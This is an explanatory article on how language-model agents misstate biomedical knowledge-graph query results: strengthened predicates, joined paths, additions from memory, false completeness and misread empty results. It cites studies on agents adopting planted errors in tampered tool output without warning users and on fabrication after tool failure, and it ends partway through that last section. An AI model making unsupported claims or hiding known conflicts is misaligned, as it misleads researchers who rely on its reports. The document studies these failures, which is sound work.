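# Unsupported claims in language-model summaries of biomedical knowledge-graph results

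## What a graph query returns and what counts as support

A biomedical knowledge graph is a database whose nodes are entities, such as drugs, genes and diseases, and whose edges are typed relations between them. One edge might join a drug to a protein it binds, and another might join a gene to a disease. Biologists build these graphs because the facts they need are spread across dozens of databases with different formats and identifiers. Researchers used to need a specialised query language to search a graph, but now they can ask an agent a question in plain English. An agent is a language model that calls tools and uses the results to decide what to do next. Here, it writes the database query and reports the results in prose.

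When a language model summarizes query results, nothing in the process ensures that each sentence matches something the database returned. Sometimes a sentence claims more than the results support, and a reader who sees only the summary can't tell which sentence it is.

### Nodes, edges and paths

The graphs vary in size and purpose. The Scalable Precision Medicine Open Knowledge Engine (SPOKE), from the University of California, San Francisco, is one of the largest. *The scalable precision medicine open knowledge engine (SPOKE)* (Morris, Soman and colleagues, 2023) describes 27 million nodes and 53 million edges, which scripts rebuild every week from 41 source databases. *An agentic AI framework connecting language models to electronic health records* (Bellucci, Gu and colleagues, 2026) reports about 44.7 million nodes, most of them proteins, and 132.7 million edges in a build from September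 2025. PrimeKG is far smaller and centres on disease. *Building a knowledge graph to enable precision medicine* (Chandak, Huang and Zitnik, 2023) describes how it merged 20 resources into 129,375 nodes and about 4 million edges. The Clinical Knowledge Graph exists mainly to help interpret protein measurements. *A knowledge graph to interpret clinical proteomics data* (Santos, Colaço and colleagues, 2022) reports close to 20 million nodes and 220 million edges. More than 50 million of those edges link a publication to a protein, drug, disease or tissue that software found named in its text.

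An edge's predicate is its named relation, such as "inhibits" or "associated with". A record is one edge as the tool returned it, including its two entities, its predicate and any score, source or evidence type.

SPOKE's predicates follow, where practical, the Biolink Model, a shared schema for biomedical knowledge. In Biolink, an edge has a subject, a predicate and an object, and may have qualifiers that narrow its meaning. The model's documentation gives the example that late-stage Ebola has the phenotype severe bleeding, with 92% penetrance in adults. Omitting "late-stage" or "in adults" changes the meaning. Publications and confidence scores are metadata that support the statement but aren't part of its meaning. The predicates form a hierarchy with "related to" at the top. A paraphrase can safely use a predicate higher in the hierarchy, since anything that inhibits a gene is also related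 to it, but using a lower one requires evidence that the record doesn't contain.

Predicates can also mean less than their names suggest. SPOKE has a "resembles" edge between diseases, which Morris and colleagues derive from how often the two disease terms appear in the same papers, compared with chance. If an agent reads "resembles" and writes that the two diseases have similar symptoms, the edge doesn't support that claim.

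Provenance is information about where a record came from and how it was established. SPOKE stores it on the edges. In PrimeKG, Chandak and colleagues list only the relation and the index numbers of the two nodes for each edge, so an agent reading those fields can't tell a well-studied association from one with little evidence. In *Desiderata for a biomedical knowledge network*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue that every assertion should include its source, extraction method and type of evidence.

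Two entities with no edge between them may still be connected through others. A chain of edges like that is a path, and each edge in it is one hop. Chandak and colleagues illustrate PrimeKG with paths that run from autism to the drug risperidone through intermediate nodes. A path from a drug to a disease does not by itself suggest that the drug helps, because even a direct edge between the two may be a contraindication, meaning the drug should not be used. Among the edges in PrimeKG that join drugs and diseases directly, contraindications outnumber indications (doctors prescribe the drug for the disease) by more than three to one.

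### From question to summary

Bellucci and colleagues built an agent system called MedCP, which queries SPOKE alongside hospital records. It goes through the steps that matter here.

When the user asks a question, the agent can call a tool that returns the graph's schema, which lists the kinds of node and edge and which way each edge points. The agent uses the schema to write a query in Cypher, the query language of the Neo4j database that holds SPOKE. A second tool runs the query and returns a list of records in JSON, a structured text format. The agent reads the records and either queries again or writes its answer. MedCP also saves the queries and logs on the user's machine so someone can check later.

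Before any query can work, the name in the question has to match a node in the graph. In *Biomedical knowledge graph-optimized prompt generation for large language models*, Soman, Rose and colleagues (2024) describe an earlier SPOKE system that made this lookup an explicit step in a fixed sequence. A language model extracted the disease name from the question. A second model turned the name into a list of 384 numbers that represent its meaning, and the system chose the disease node with the closest numbers. They report that this found the right node 99.7% of the time.

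Their system then used a mechanical rule to rewrite each record as a sentence. The edge between hypertension and the gene VHL became "disease hypertension associates Gene VHL", which is clumsy but adds nothing to the record. The language model that writes the final answer has to write more natural English, so it must choose a verb. "Is associated with", "plays a role in" and "contributes to" all read smoothly, but they don't mean the same thing.

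The agent writes from two sources. One is the tool output, which is everything the tools returned, including row counts, error messages and empty lists. The other is parametric memory, which is whatever the model can state from training alone. Both end up in the same paragraph, and ordinary prose doesn't show which source each sentence came from.

### An invented example

The drugs, genes and results in this example are invented. A user asks an agent which drugs are linked to Disease C, and how. The agent finds the node for Disease C and queries for every edge within two hops of it. Forty rows match, and the tool shows three of them.

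| Record | Content | Provenance returned |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | Drug A inhibits Gene B | Curated |
| R2 | Gene B is associated with Disease C | Text-mined, score 0.31, one paper |
| R3 | Drug D was studied in a trial for Disease C | None |

The agent drafts this summary: "Drug A inhibits Gene B. Gene B causes Disease C, and Drug A treats the disease. Drug D was studied in a trial for Disease C. Gene E also contributes to the disease. No other drugs are linked to it."

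Checking a language model's summary requires breaking it into claims, meaning statements that someone can check one at a time. A claim is supported if it follows from the retrieved records and unsupported otherwise, even if it is true.

| Claim | Supported? | Kind of error |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Drug A inhibits Gene B | Yes | |
| 2. Gene B causes Disease C | No | Strengthened predicate |
| 3. Drug A treats Disease C | No | Joined path |
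| 4. Drug D was studied in a trial for Disease C | Yes | |
| 5. Gene E also contributes to Disease C | No | Addition from memory |
| 6. No other drugs are linked to Disease C | No | False completeness |

Claim 2 is unsupported because it states a stronger relation than the association in R2. R2 has a low score and rests on a single paper, but even with a score of 0.99 and a hundred papers behind it, it would still be an association. SPOKE also separates these relations, using "causes" for edges from organisms to the diseases they cause and "associates" for edges between genes and diseases.

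Claim 3 presents a two-hop path as a direct edge. R1 and R2 connect Drug A to Disease C through Gene B, but R2 doesn't specify whether the disease is associated with too much or too little of the gene's activity. If it's too little, inhibiting the gene could make the disease worse. Under the Biolink Model's *Slot* entry for "treats", asserting that predicate also calls for strong evidence, such as regulatory approval or a passed phase 3 trial. Curators may create a "treats" edge on weaker grounds, but only as a prediction that points back to the edges behind it. The agent could have done much the same by writing that Drug A inhibits a gene associated with Disease C, which makes the drug a candidate for study.

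Claim 4 is supported as written, but a small rewording could make it unsupported. Under the Biolink Model's *Slot* entry for "in clinical trials for", curators should use the predicate regardless of the trial's phase or outcome. A drug that failed in a trial can therefore have this record, so the record would not support "Drug D showed promise in a trial."

Gene E appears in none of the three records, so claim 5 most likely came from the model's training. The 37 rows the tool didn't show may well include an edge for Gene E, but the claim would still be unsupported because the agent never received those rows.

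Those 37 rows also leave claim 6 unsupported, since any of them could name another drug. Even if the agent had seen all 40 rows, it could only have written that the query found no other drugs in this graph. One database can't settle whether other drugs exist for the disease.

Two more kinds of error don't appear in the draft. A summary can reverse the direction of an edge, as in "Gene B inhibits Drug A". Reversal is harmless with a symmetric predicate such as "resembles" but very harmful with a directed one. A summary can also invent numbers or citations, for instance by crediting R2 to "several studies" or adding a phase to the trial in R3. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, include this second kind of error in their list of medical errors and give the example of an answer that cites a nonexistent phase III trial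 with 90% efficacy.

### Faithful and true

A summary is faithful if the retrieved records support everything it claims about the results, whether or not those claims are true. If Gene E does contribute to Disease C, claim 5 is true but unfaithful, because a reader who looks for the record behind it won't find one. Claim 1 would be faithful but false if the curators behind R1 had misread an experiment and Drug A had no effect on Gene B. Real graphs can contain such errors too. Soman and colleagues, who work on SPOKE, do not assert that it is free of errors or ready for clinical use.

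Bellucci and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 which of five genes is associated with both opiate dependence and small cell lung carcinoma. From memory, both models chose *RBFOX1*, a reasonable guess given the gene's large literature on psychiatric conditions and substance use. The benchmark's answer is *ADGRV1*, which GPT-5.5 reached once it could query the SPOKE graph. If an agent retrieved the *ADGRV1* record but wrote *RBFOX1* in its summary, the summary would be unfaithful regardless of what geneticists later found about either gene.

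People call both failures "hallucination", mostly for historical reasons. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, trace the word to machine translation, where it meant output unrelated to the source text. Summarisation researchers then used it for content that the source document does not support, whether or not that content is true. Later, as models began to answer questions without a source document, it came to mean fluent text that is factually wrong. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) lists "faithfulness", "factual errors" and "factual consistency" among the terms that researchers have used for the phenomenon. A newer survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), divides hallucination into factuality hallucination and faithfulness hallucination. Kim and colleagues define medical hallucination as any misleading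 medical content. On a natural reading of that definition, claim 5 would not count as a hallucination if Gene E does contribute to the disease, while claim 1 would count as one if R1 is wrong. A faithfulness test would still reject claim 5 and accept claim 1.

Studies disagree on how often unsupported additions are true. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) asked trained annotators to check one-sentence summaries of 500 BBC articles for hallucinations, not counting paraphrase or valid inference. More than 70% of the summaries contained hallucinations, and over 90% of the material brought in from outside the article was wrong. In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) found that much of the unsupported content was factual. Both studies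 used systems that are now very old, and neither involved graphs. Maynez and colleagues also noticed that pretrained models' additions were true more often than those of other models. If that trend has held, today's additions are right more often, and a reader is less likely to catch the wrong ones by noticing that they sound odd.

Liu and colleagues want anyone who uses the word "hallucination" to say first what the claims are being judged against. In their example, a passage states that Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street, and a model asked for his address answers that he is fictional and has none. That answer is wrong according to the passage but correct about the real world. Under their scheme, each claim is true, false or unknown, and only a false claim is a hallucination. If the invented summary is judged against the tool output, claims 2, 3, 5 and 6 are all unknown, because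 nothing in the three records contradicts them. The draft then contains no hallucinations, although counting unsupported claims would catch all four. Treating whatever the records omit as false would be wrong here, because the tool showed only 3 of 40 rows.

The stricter test has a drawback, since it also counts true and useful background against a summary. Maynez and colleagues accept such additions in news summaries if they are factual and improve the summary, and they note that researchers have not reached a consensus on this. The case for strictness is stronger with graph results, because the user asked what the database holds and an added association comes with no source or score to check. An agent can still offer background if it states that the background comes from outside the results, because it is then no longer making a claim about them.

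## Wrong, partial and weak records

An agent can report its records exactly and still mislead the reader when the fault is in the records. The query may have matched the wrong disease, or an edge may come from software that misread an abstract. Checking the summary against the tool output does not reveal either error.

### Queries that fetch the wrong records

Every query starts from a name. An exact match on "MS" finds nothing if the node's name is "multiple sclerosis", but the agent can at least detect the empty result. A lookup that picks the closest match, like the one Soman and colleagues built for SPOKE, returns a node for any name unless it has a similarity cut-off. A question about a disease missing from the graph can then retrieve records about a similar disease.

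Sometimes the mix-up is already in the graph. Wu and colleagues warn about mappings between vocabularies that treat a broader term as equivalent to a narrower one. If a builder mapped "diabetes" to "type 2 diabetes", the graph would record everything the sources reported about diabetes in general as a fact about type 2.

Once it has the right node, the agent still has to follow the right predicate in the right direction. Pusch and Conrad (2024), in *Combining LLMs and Knowledge Graphs to Reduce Hallucinations in Question Answering*, built a program that checks and corrects Cypher queries before they run. In their example, a user asks which drugs have a contraindication for multiple sclerosis, and a model writes this:

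```
MATCH (d:pathway {name:"multiple sclerosis"})-[:contraindication]->(dr:drug)
RETURN dr
```

In Cypher, round brackets hold nodes, square brackets hold the predicate, and the arrow shows which way the edge runs. The query labels multiple sclerosis as a pathway when it is a disease. Its arrow runs from the disease to the drug, but the graph's edges run from the drug to the disease. It also returns everything stored on each drug node, although the user only wanted names. The checker looks up the type of each named entity, confirms that the relation fits that type, turns round any arrow that runs against the graph, and makes the query return names:

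```
MATCH (d:disease {name:"multiple sclerosis"})<-[:contraindication]-(dr:drug)
RETURN dr.name
```

Pusch and Conrad tested the system on the part of PrimeKG within two hops of multiple sclerosis, using 50 questions they wrote. GPT-4 Turbo answered 47 correctly, GPT-4o 40, and the best open model, Llama 3 70B, 23. The journal version, *Combining LLMs and Knowledge Graphs to Reduce Hallucinations in Biomedical Question Answering* (Pusch and Conrad, 2025), reports 90% for GPT-4 Turbo instead of 94%. The checker helped some models much more than others. GPT-4o kept returning whole nodes, an error that is easy to repair, and would have had hardly any correct answers without the checker. GPT-4 Turbo made fewer mistakes, and the checker could fix only 23% of them.

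The checker can't catch a valid query that answers a different question from the one the user asked. If a model picks "indication" instead of "contraindication", the node types and arrow are still correct and the database returns real records, but the user gets a list of treatments instead of drugs to avoid. A reversed arrow can cause the same problem when both nodes are genes. The schema permits "regulates" in either direction, so the query can return the genes that regulate a given gene when the user wanted the genes it regulates. Between a drug and a disease, a reversed arrow returns nothing, because no edges run that way.

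The 50 questions were probably easier than real ones. Pusch and Conrad built them from paths they already knew had results, and their system depended heavily on the question's wording exactly matching the names in the graph.

*Benchmarking Large Language Models on Heterogeneous Cognitive and Biomedical Knowledge Graphs* (Sarabadani, Rahsepar Fard and Jeirani, November 2026) is a larger test that asked five models 150 questions about five graphs: DrugBank (drugs and their targets), GDPKG-LLM (genes, diseases and drug response), and three resources on cognition and brain imaging. Fifty questions need one hop, 70 need several, and 30 need the model to combine different parts of the graphs. Each question has a reference query, whose result is the reference answer. The models answered every question twice, once by writing a query and once from memory.

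A query counts as parseable if the database can read it. It counts as equivalent if it returns exactly what the reference query returns.

| Model | Parseable | Equivalent | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96% | 91% | 5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | 92% | 86% | 6 |
| Llama 3 | 87% | 72% | 15 |
| Qwen | 85% | 70% | 15 |
| BioGPT | 89% | 63% | 26 |

The last column is worrying because it covers queries that the database accepted but that didn't produce the right result. Some of those results may have been empty, but the rest would have looked like any other list of records. Sarabadani and colleagues attribute the difference to joins, where a model writes valid syntax but connects the wrong entities when a question takes several hops. GPT-5.1 matched the reference answer on 95% of one-hop questions and 88% of multi-hop ones, while BioGPT, a model trained on biomedical papers, fell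 from 80% to 45%.

The benchmark has serious weaknesses, though. Its hallucination rate is the share of answers with at least one claim that isn't in the graph. Sarabadani and colleagues conclude that access to the graph lowered this rate for every model, but they report rates only for answers from memory. Those rates range from 7% for GPT-5.1 to 30% for BioGPT. They also promise in their methods section to give confidence intervals and classify failures into five types, but the results contain neither.

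Some of the numbers are also hard to reconcile. A score of 95% on 50 questions means 47.5 correct answers, which is impossible unless the score is an average of several runs, and the published procedure includes no repeats. When the model writes a query, equivalence and exact match of the answer have the same formula, yet their scores differ. Weighted by the number of questions, Gemini scores about 78% on exact match and 86% on equivalence. The gap could come from the step in which the model turns the query result into an answer. If so, Gemini retrieved the right result and then reported something else. It is unclear from the paper whether this happened, so the 91% for GPT-5.1 is best read as a rough figure.

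### Row limits and long output

A correct query can match far more rows than the agent receives. Tools cap their output to save space, and an agent can add a LIMIT clause to its own query. Cypher doesn't guarantee row order without an ORDER BY clause, so the rows the agent receives may not be the most important or the best supported.

How an agent treats a capped result depends heavily on how the tool describes it. Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, studied a research assistant that the Pilsudski Institute in New York uses to search a historical archive. Its date search returned at most 20 documents and introduced them with the words "Found 20 document(s)". For 1920, the archive held 4,772 matches. The fault was in the formatter, the code that turns a tool's result into text for the model. The search worked as designed.

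The same system had other faults of this kind. A tool for searching inside a document reported that it had searched the full text when it had stopped at one million characters, and it missed a term that began 72 characters later. A draft of the tool presented estimated page numbers as exact. Documents and page scans were numbered separately, but the output never labeled which type a number referred to. Almost every document number was also the number of an unrelated scan, so an agent that mixed them up got the wrong page without an error message.

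Jeffries then tested how much the wording mattered. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered questions using the faulty text and a version that supplied the missing facts. The underlying results were the same for both. Each figure in the table is the share of 120 answers that claimed something false or beyond the evidence.

| What the faulty wording left out | Faulty wording | Clear wording |
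|---|---|---|
| The limit on how much text the tool searched | 100% | 8% |
| The number of matches beyond the cap | 62% | 0% |
| That a page number was an estimate | 100% | 20% |
| Which numbering system an ID belonged to | 100% | 94% |

The figure in the second row would be higher under a stricter rule, because Jeffries accepted "the search found 20 documents" and rejected only claims about the whole archive. Claim 6 in the invented example would likewise be supported if it reported only what the search found, but the agent's draft claimed more.

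Clear wording barely helped with the ID numbers. When users asked for a scan number and the output contained only a document number, the agents usually gave the document number instead. Only 7 of 120 answers said that the output had no scan number. Graphs that identify nodes by bare index numbers, as PrimeKG's edge list does, could lead to the same mistake.

A second model that checks the answer doesn't solve the problem if it reads the same text. Jeffries wrote false answers for the three kinds of fault that clear wording had helped with and showed them to three verifier models. The verifiers accepted all 90 under the faulty wording and rejected all 90 under the clear wording. One claim they accepted was that the archive held only 20 documents, although "Found 20 document(s)" did not strictly support it.

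In a separate control, verifiers judged 46 false answers that agents had written. With only the tool output to go on, they accepted 96% as supported and 98% as correct. When they also had the missing facts, they accepted 61% as supported and none as correct. The verifiers could therefore recognise these errors, but not from the tool output alone.

This was an archive rather than a graph, and the clear wording also included instructions on how to handle the result, so disclosure alone doesn't explain the effect. But row limits cause the same problem in graph tools. A tool that prints "3 records found" after matching 40 misleads the agent in the same way as the archive's date search.

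Some systems avoid cutting the output by saving it to a file, which the agent can open as needed. *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* (Zhang, Chundur and colleagues, 2026) measured how this affects accuracy. Agents answered 158 multiple-choice questions by running PHREEQC, a program that simulates water chemistry. In one condition, the tool pasted the simulator's report into the conversation, cutting it off at 100,000 characters. In the other, the tool returned a table of contents, and the agent chose which lines to read.

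PHREEQC always gives the same output for the same input, so Zhang and colleagues could rerun all 11,007 of the agents' simulator calls and see where answers went wrong. GPT-5.2 computed the right value about equally often with the report pasted in (65.0% of the time) and with the table of contents (62.5%). When it had computed the right value, it gave that value as its answer 95.3% of the time with the report, but only 82.4% of the time with the table of contents.

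The reason was which file the agent read. Agents could ask the simulator to write chosen values to a small extra file, which gave more digits than the report. With a table of contents, GPT-5.2 did not open the report in 60% of runs and usually relied on its own file. In one GPT-5.1 run, the report gave a pH of 2.751, the correct option, but the agent's own file gave 2.75065. GPT-5.1 cut off the last digits instead of rounding and chose 2.750.

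To rule out differences in the simulations, Zhang and colleagues stopped GPT-5.2 just after its first successful simulation and continued from the same point under each condition. Accuracy was 71.2% with the report pasted in and 61.8% without it, a loss of 9.4 points. GPT-5.1 also lost accuracy. GPT-5.4 and two Claude models showed no net loss, although GPT-5.4 skipped the report in about 40% of runs.

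Telling the agents to round correctly didn't help. Telling them that the report was the authoritative file helped, and they then answered correctly about 99% of the time when they had seen the right value. Pasting in every report that fit worked about as well.

Rounding errors won't occur with most graph results, such as gene names, but the summary still depends on which results the agent reads. An agent that saves 4,000 rows to a file may write its summary from the first page or from a short extract it made itself. Zhang and colleagues cite Petrova, Mazniak and State (2026), who found that agents rarely request the rest of a tool response that was too long to show at once.

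An agent's query also produces an extract, because its RETURN clause decides which fields come back. If the query requests only names, no score or source reaches the summary. Pusch and Conrad's checker rewrites queries to return only names, and a model then writes the answer from that list. This suits a user who wants a list of drugs, but it removes the information that would show how good the evidence is.

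### Curated, text-mined and predicted edges

The evidence behind edges varies widely. Curators create some edges after reading papers or reviewing data. Text-mining software extracts others from abstracts, and prediction programs propose edges that no source has stated. One graph can contain all three kinds under the same predicate.

Biolink has two labels for telling them apart. One is the knowledge level, which describes the kind of statement an edge makes. The Biolink Model's *Enum* entry for it lists six values:

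| Knowledge level | What the edge reports |
|---|---|
| Knowledge assertion | Something put forward as true on direct evidence |
| Logical entailment | A conclusion that must hold if other statements do |
| Prediction | A possible fact, inferred from indirect evidence |
| Statistical association | A correlation within one dataset |
| Observation | Something that happened, with no analysis or broader conclusion |
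| Not provided | Nothing is known about the level |

Confusing these levels can reverse the meaning of a record. The documentation gives the example of a correlation between metformin prescriptions and diabetes diagnoses in health records. Someone could use it to predict that metformin treats diabetes or, just as easily, that it causes diabetes. Observations can also be misread. If 56,362 people report taking melatonin for migraines, the record doesn't show whether it worked.

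The other label, agent type, identifies who or what produced the edge. An "agent" here can be a human curator or any kind of software, not only a language model with tools. The Biolink Model's *Enum* entry for agent type separates people from automated agents such as text-mining tools and computational models. It also has a value for edges that software produced and a person then checked.

A computational model can be as simple as one rule. In the documentation's example, a program imports clinical trial data and creates a "treats" edge whenever a drug has reached phase 2 or 3. The edge should carry the level "prediction", since the trial registry recorded only that researchers were testing the drug. Such a rule, applied to the invented example, could turn "Drug D was studied in a trial for Disease C" into "Drug D treats Disease C". An agent that reads only the predicate will then report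 a treatment, and anyone who checks its sentence against the predicate will find that they match.

The Biolink Model generally treats assertions as stronger than entailments, and entailments as stronger than predictions. Text-mined edges usually fall outside this ranking because their level is most often "not provided". Text-mining software can find a relation between two concepts in a sentence, but it typically can't determine whether the author was asserting the relation, predicting it or merely noting that it occurred. The documentation warns that text-mining tools misread concepts and relations and drop important context, and it advises users to check the source text, which an agent with access only to the graph can't do.

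By 2019, SemMedDB held about 98 million relations that a rule-based program called SemRep had extracted from the titles and abstracts in PubMed. *Broad-coverage biomedical relation extraction with SemRep* (2020) reports a test on 500 sentences containing 1,371 known relations. When both concepts and the predicate had to match exactly, 55% of the relations SemRep extracted were correct, and it found 34% of the known ones. A more lenient count, which allowed for interchangeable concepts and for mistakes in the test set, raised these figures to 69% and 42%.

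Other published figures vary because they measure different things. *A semantic relationship mining method among disorders, genes, and drugs* (2020) gives 86% precision for SemMedDB, but only for the 435 results its own search method returned. In the same comparison, results from PharmGKB, KEGG and UniProt, which rely much more on curators, were all correct. *Enhancing the coverage of SemRep using a relation classification approach* (2024) describes a newer classifier that finds relations SemRep misses. Of 506 new relations checked by hand, 23 from each of 22 relation types, 67% were right. Because each type was sampled equally, the figure doesn't reflect how common each type is.

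Some graph builders filter these relations before using them. *SemaTyP* (2018), a method for finding new uses for drugs, omits every relation that SemRep extracted only once, which reduced 39.1 million relations to 17.7 million. This filter removes many one-off misreadings but is less effective against phrases that SemRep misreads every time. It also removes any true finding that only one abstract reported.

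At 69% precision, a perfectly faithful summary of ten text-mined records would contain about three wrong claims on average. If errors on different edges are independent, both edges of a two-hop path are correct only about 48% of the time (0.69 × 0.69). These figures count a relation as correct if the abstract states it, but the abstract may be wrong, so the true error rate could be higher. Newer extraction software may well do better than SemRep, but a graph keeps its old edges until someone rebuilds it.

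### Having agents check the graph

If an agent could spot bad edges, it could leave them out or warn the reader. *BioKGBench* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2024) tested whether agents can spot such errors in the Clinical Knowledge Graph. The agent retrieved a node or relation from the graph. It then looked for evidence in the protein databases UniProt and STRING or in published papers, and judged whether that evidence supported or refuted what the graph held.

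Annotators labelled 96 of the benchmark's 225 cases "refute". By the percentages that Lin and colleagues give, 29 of these were among the 100 cases about nodes and 67 among the 125 about relations. Some nodes stood for entries that the source database had since deleted, and others had wrong or incomplete attributes. Some edges contradicted current databases or papers. The annotators also used "refute" where the sources confirmed a relation that the graph lacked. Unlike a false edge, a missing edge misleads a reader only if the summary implies that the graph is complete.

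The 96 errors don't give an error rate for the graph, because Lin and colleagues put the cases together to test agents, and about 30% of the cases concern relations that the graph didn't contain. The errors do show how a graph goes out of date. The source databases had changed by May 2024, when Lin and colleagues made the comparison, but the graph had not. Wu and colleagues call this "knowledge drift" and want tools that compare successive versions of a graph and alert curators when meanings change.

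The agents did much worse than the annotators. Lin and colleagues built a team of three agents: one led, one queried the graph and one looked for outside evidence. With GPT-4, the team's verdict matched the label 64.5% of the time with evidence from web databases and 61.5% with evidence from papers. Answering "support" every time would have matched 129 of the 225 labels, or 57%. With Llama 3 70B, the scores were 38.1% and 41.5%, respectively. The team often failed because the models found the right answer but kept exchanging messages without submitting it.

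Retrieving facts from the graph was not the main obstacle. In a separate test on the same graph, GPT-4 with ready-made query tools gave exactly the right set of answers to 79.2% of questions. Both models are now old, and current ones would probably do better at checking as well. But these agents had clear instructions to look for a specific error and a place to look for it, which an agent that is only summarizing query results usually lacks.

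### What agents do with a wrong record

An agent might also detect a wrong record because it contradicts what the model learned in training. Yang, Song and colleagues tested this in *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) by tampering with what tools returned to 14 models. For web search, they used 418 factual questions and rewrote the search results so that a wrong answer fitted naturally into the text. In some runs the wrong answer was plausible, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one, and in others it was an unrelated value or an invented name.

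The models used the plausible wrong answer 68.0% of the time, invented or implausible values 36.9% of the time, and unrelated ones 12.6% of the time. When a model had answered a question correctly without searching, it was less likely to switch to the plausible wrong answer, but still did so 56.4% of the time. For example, all 14 models correctly answered that Laika was the first animal to orbit the Earth, but several changed their answer to Albert II after reading the altered results. In a smaller test, four stronger models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.4, adopted the wrong answer about half the time, and between 33% and 40% of the time when they had originally answered correctly.

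The agents rarely warned the user. Across web search and a code-execution tool, 4.2% of the answers that contained a planted error came with a warning, or 1.5% excluding one unusually cautious model. Some agents had noticed the conflict. On search questions where Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite adopted the error, 62.8% of the available summaries of its reasoning mentioned the conflict, but none of the corresponding answers mentioned it.

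Yang and colleagues did not test a knowledge graph, so the rate at which models adopt a wrong edge is unknown. The adoption rate for errors differed between tools, at 40.1% for summaries from another model and 35.5% for code execution. But a wrong edge would usually resemble the plausible errors, since it names a real gene or drug of the right type. Biomedical graphs also contain many obscure relations that a model can't check from memory. In the search test, the models adopted more errors on fast-changing facts, which they were less likely to know.

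Users usually want the agent to rely on the record. GPT-5.5 was right to replace *RBFOX1* with *ADGRV1* once it could query SPOKE. But if the *ADGRV1* edge had been a text-mining error, the same behaviour would have produced a wrong answer, and the record might have looked the same. The agent can at least report what the graph holds, what kind of evidence supports it, and, separately, any conflict with what the model recalls.

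Yang and colleagues tried several ways to make models more careful. With no extra instructions, a subset of six models adopted plausible search errors 75.4% of the time. Asking the models to verify conflicts with further tool calls lowered this rate to 70.0% without reducing accuracy on correct results. Asking them to compare results with their existing knowledge lowered it to 67.6%, but accuracy on correct results fell from 94.2% to 90.9%. Labelling the results as low in reliability and telling the models to take the label into account lowered the adoption rate to 70.3%.

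A Biolink label on a weak edge may therefore do little to stop an agent from using the edge. The label can still help the reader if the agent copies it into the summary. A biologist can decide how much weight to give the link if the summary reads "One text-mined record, with a score of 0.31, links Gene B to Disease C" instead of "Gene B is associated with Disease C".

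## Empty and failed results

An agent that receives an empty result can easily write that no association exists when the only evidence is that the query returned nothing. The reader then has no record to check, as they would if the agent had relied on a weak or wrong one.

### What an empty list can mean

Suppose a user of the invented graph asks whether Drug F is linked to Disease C, and the tool returns an empty list. The graph may contain both nodes but no edge between them. A misspelt drug name would also produce an empty list, because a Cypher query for a name that matches no node returns zero rows, not an error. A timeout can too, if the tool's code turns errors into empty lists.

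| Possible cause | What the agent could check |
|---|---|
| No such edge | Whether both names match nodes and the query works for other drugs |
| Misspelt or unmatched name | Whether a separate lookup finds the name |
| Wrong predicate or direction | Whether any edge joins the two nodes, in either direction |
| Failed query | Whether the tool returned an error message or status code |
| Uncovered topic | Whether the graph's sources include this kind of relation |

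Most of these checks take one more tool call, which an agent has no reason to make if it treats the empty list as the answer.

### Why a missing edge rarely means "no"

If the agent makes every check and finds that both nodes exist but no edge joins them, the meaning of that result depends on how complete the graph is. Under a closed-world assumption, as *An Error Taxonomy for Property Graph Data* (2026) defines it, a missing statement is false, whereas under an open-world assumption it is unknown. An airline can use the closed-world assumption for its own bookings, because a passenger who isn't on the list has no seat. The assumption mostly doesn't hold for a biomedical graph, because its edges record what someone has studied, published and loaded into a source database. The survey *Graph-Mediated Large Language Model Systems in the Agentic Era* (2026) states that, under the open-world assumption,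 an empty query result doesn't establish that the relation is false in the real world.

*Plausibility Is Not Prediction* (2026) describes ReasonKG, a biomedical graph with 27.21 million edges in which many entities have none, mainly because a source database listed the entity but supplied no relation of a type the builders kept. A query for the effects of a drug with no edges returns the same empty result as a query for a drug that biologists tested thoroughly and found to have no effect. The system built on ReasonKG, which predicts how cells respond when researchers disturb a gene, therefore marks missing graph evidence explicitly. Its prompt includes an instruction to treat an absent link as missing information, not as evidence of no effect.

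Even a known "none" can be hard to store in a knowledge graph. The biodiversity graph in *From Metadata to Meaning* (2026) draws on forms where researchers can select "none" for the species a publication investigated. The builders recorded that answer by leaving out the edge, but under the open-world reading, a missing edge doesn't rule out that the publication investigated some species. They ran out of time to solve this problem.

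The agent can write that its query found no edge between Drug F and Disease C. If it has searched every predicate in both directions, it can write that the graph has no direct link between them. To write that Drug F is not associated with Disease C, it needs further evidence, such as a record of a negative finding or a source documented as complete. If Drug F is missing from a regulator's full list of approved drugs, the list supports the claim that the regulator hadn't approved the drug when it published the list.

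A test on PrimeKG suggests that models treat missing edges as "no". In *Aligning Multimodal Patient Evidence with Biomedical Knowledge Graphs for Clinical LLMs* (2026), a model answered 720 questions about whether an item belonged to a set, such as whether a drug had a particular side effect. The model accepted 48.3% of the true relations when given at most 12 edges and 91.1% when given the complete list. PrimeKG lists a median of 43 side effects per drug, so a list of 12 left out the relevant one in 78% of the side-effect questions where the right answer was yes. On the side-effect questions, balanced accuracy was lower with the short list (0.642) than with no list (0.725). Warning the model that the evidence might be incomplete helped with one of the three kinds of question but not the other two.

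Complete lists worked well in this test because the correct answers apparently also came from PrimeKG. In other settings, a model that assumes PrimeKG's full list includes every side effect will be wrong about any that the graph lacks.

When a query result lacks an entity, some question-answering systems fill it in. *When Correct Edges Cannot Be Verified* (2026) contrasts supplying the missing entity from the model's memory with retrieving text and looking for the entity there. An edge from memory may be correct but have no supporting passage that a reader could check.

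### What agents report when a tool fails

*Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev et al., 2026) tested how honestly models report a failure by giving them tools that never work. Each of its 1,024 items asked for an exact value, such as a bank balance or a patient's latest haemoglobin, from one of 16 invented kinds of internal system. The model had to call the tool on its first turn, could call it again on the next two, and was then blocked from calling it. Every call returned the same unusable result, so retrying couldn't help. The accounts and patients were fictional, so the model couldn't know the value from training either.

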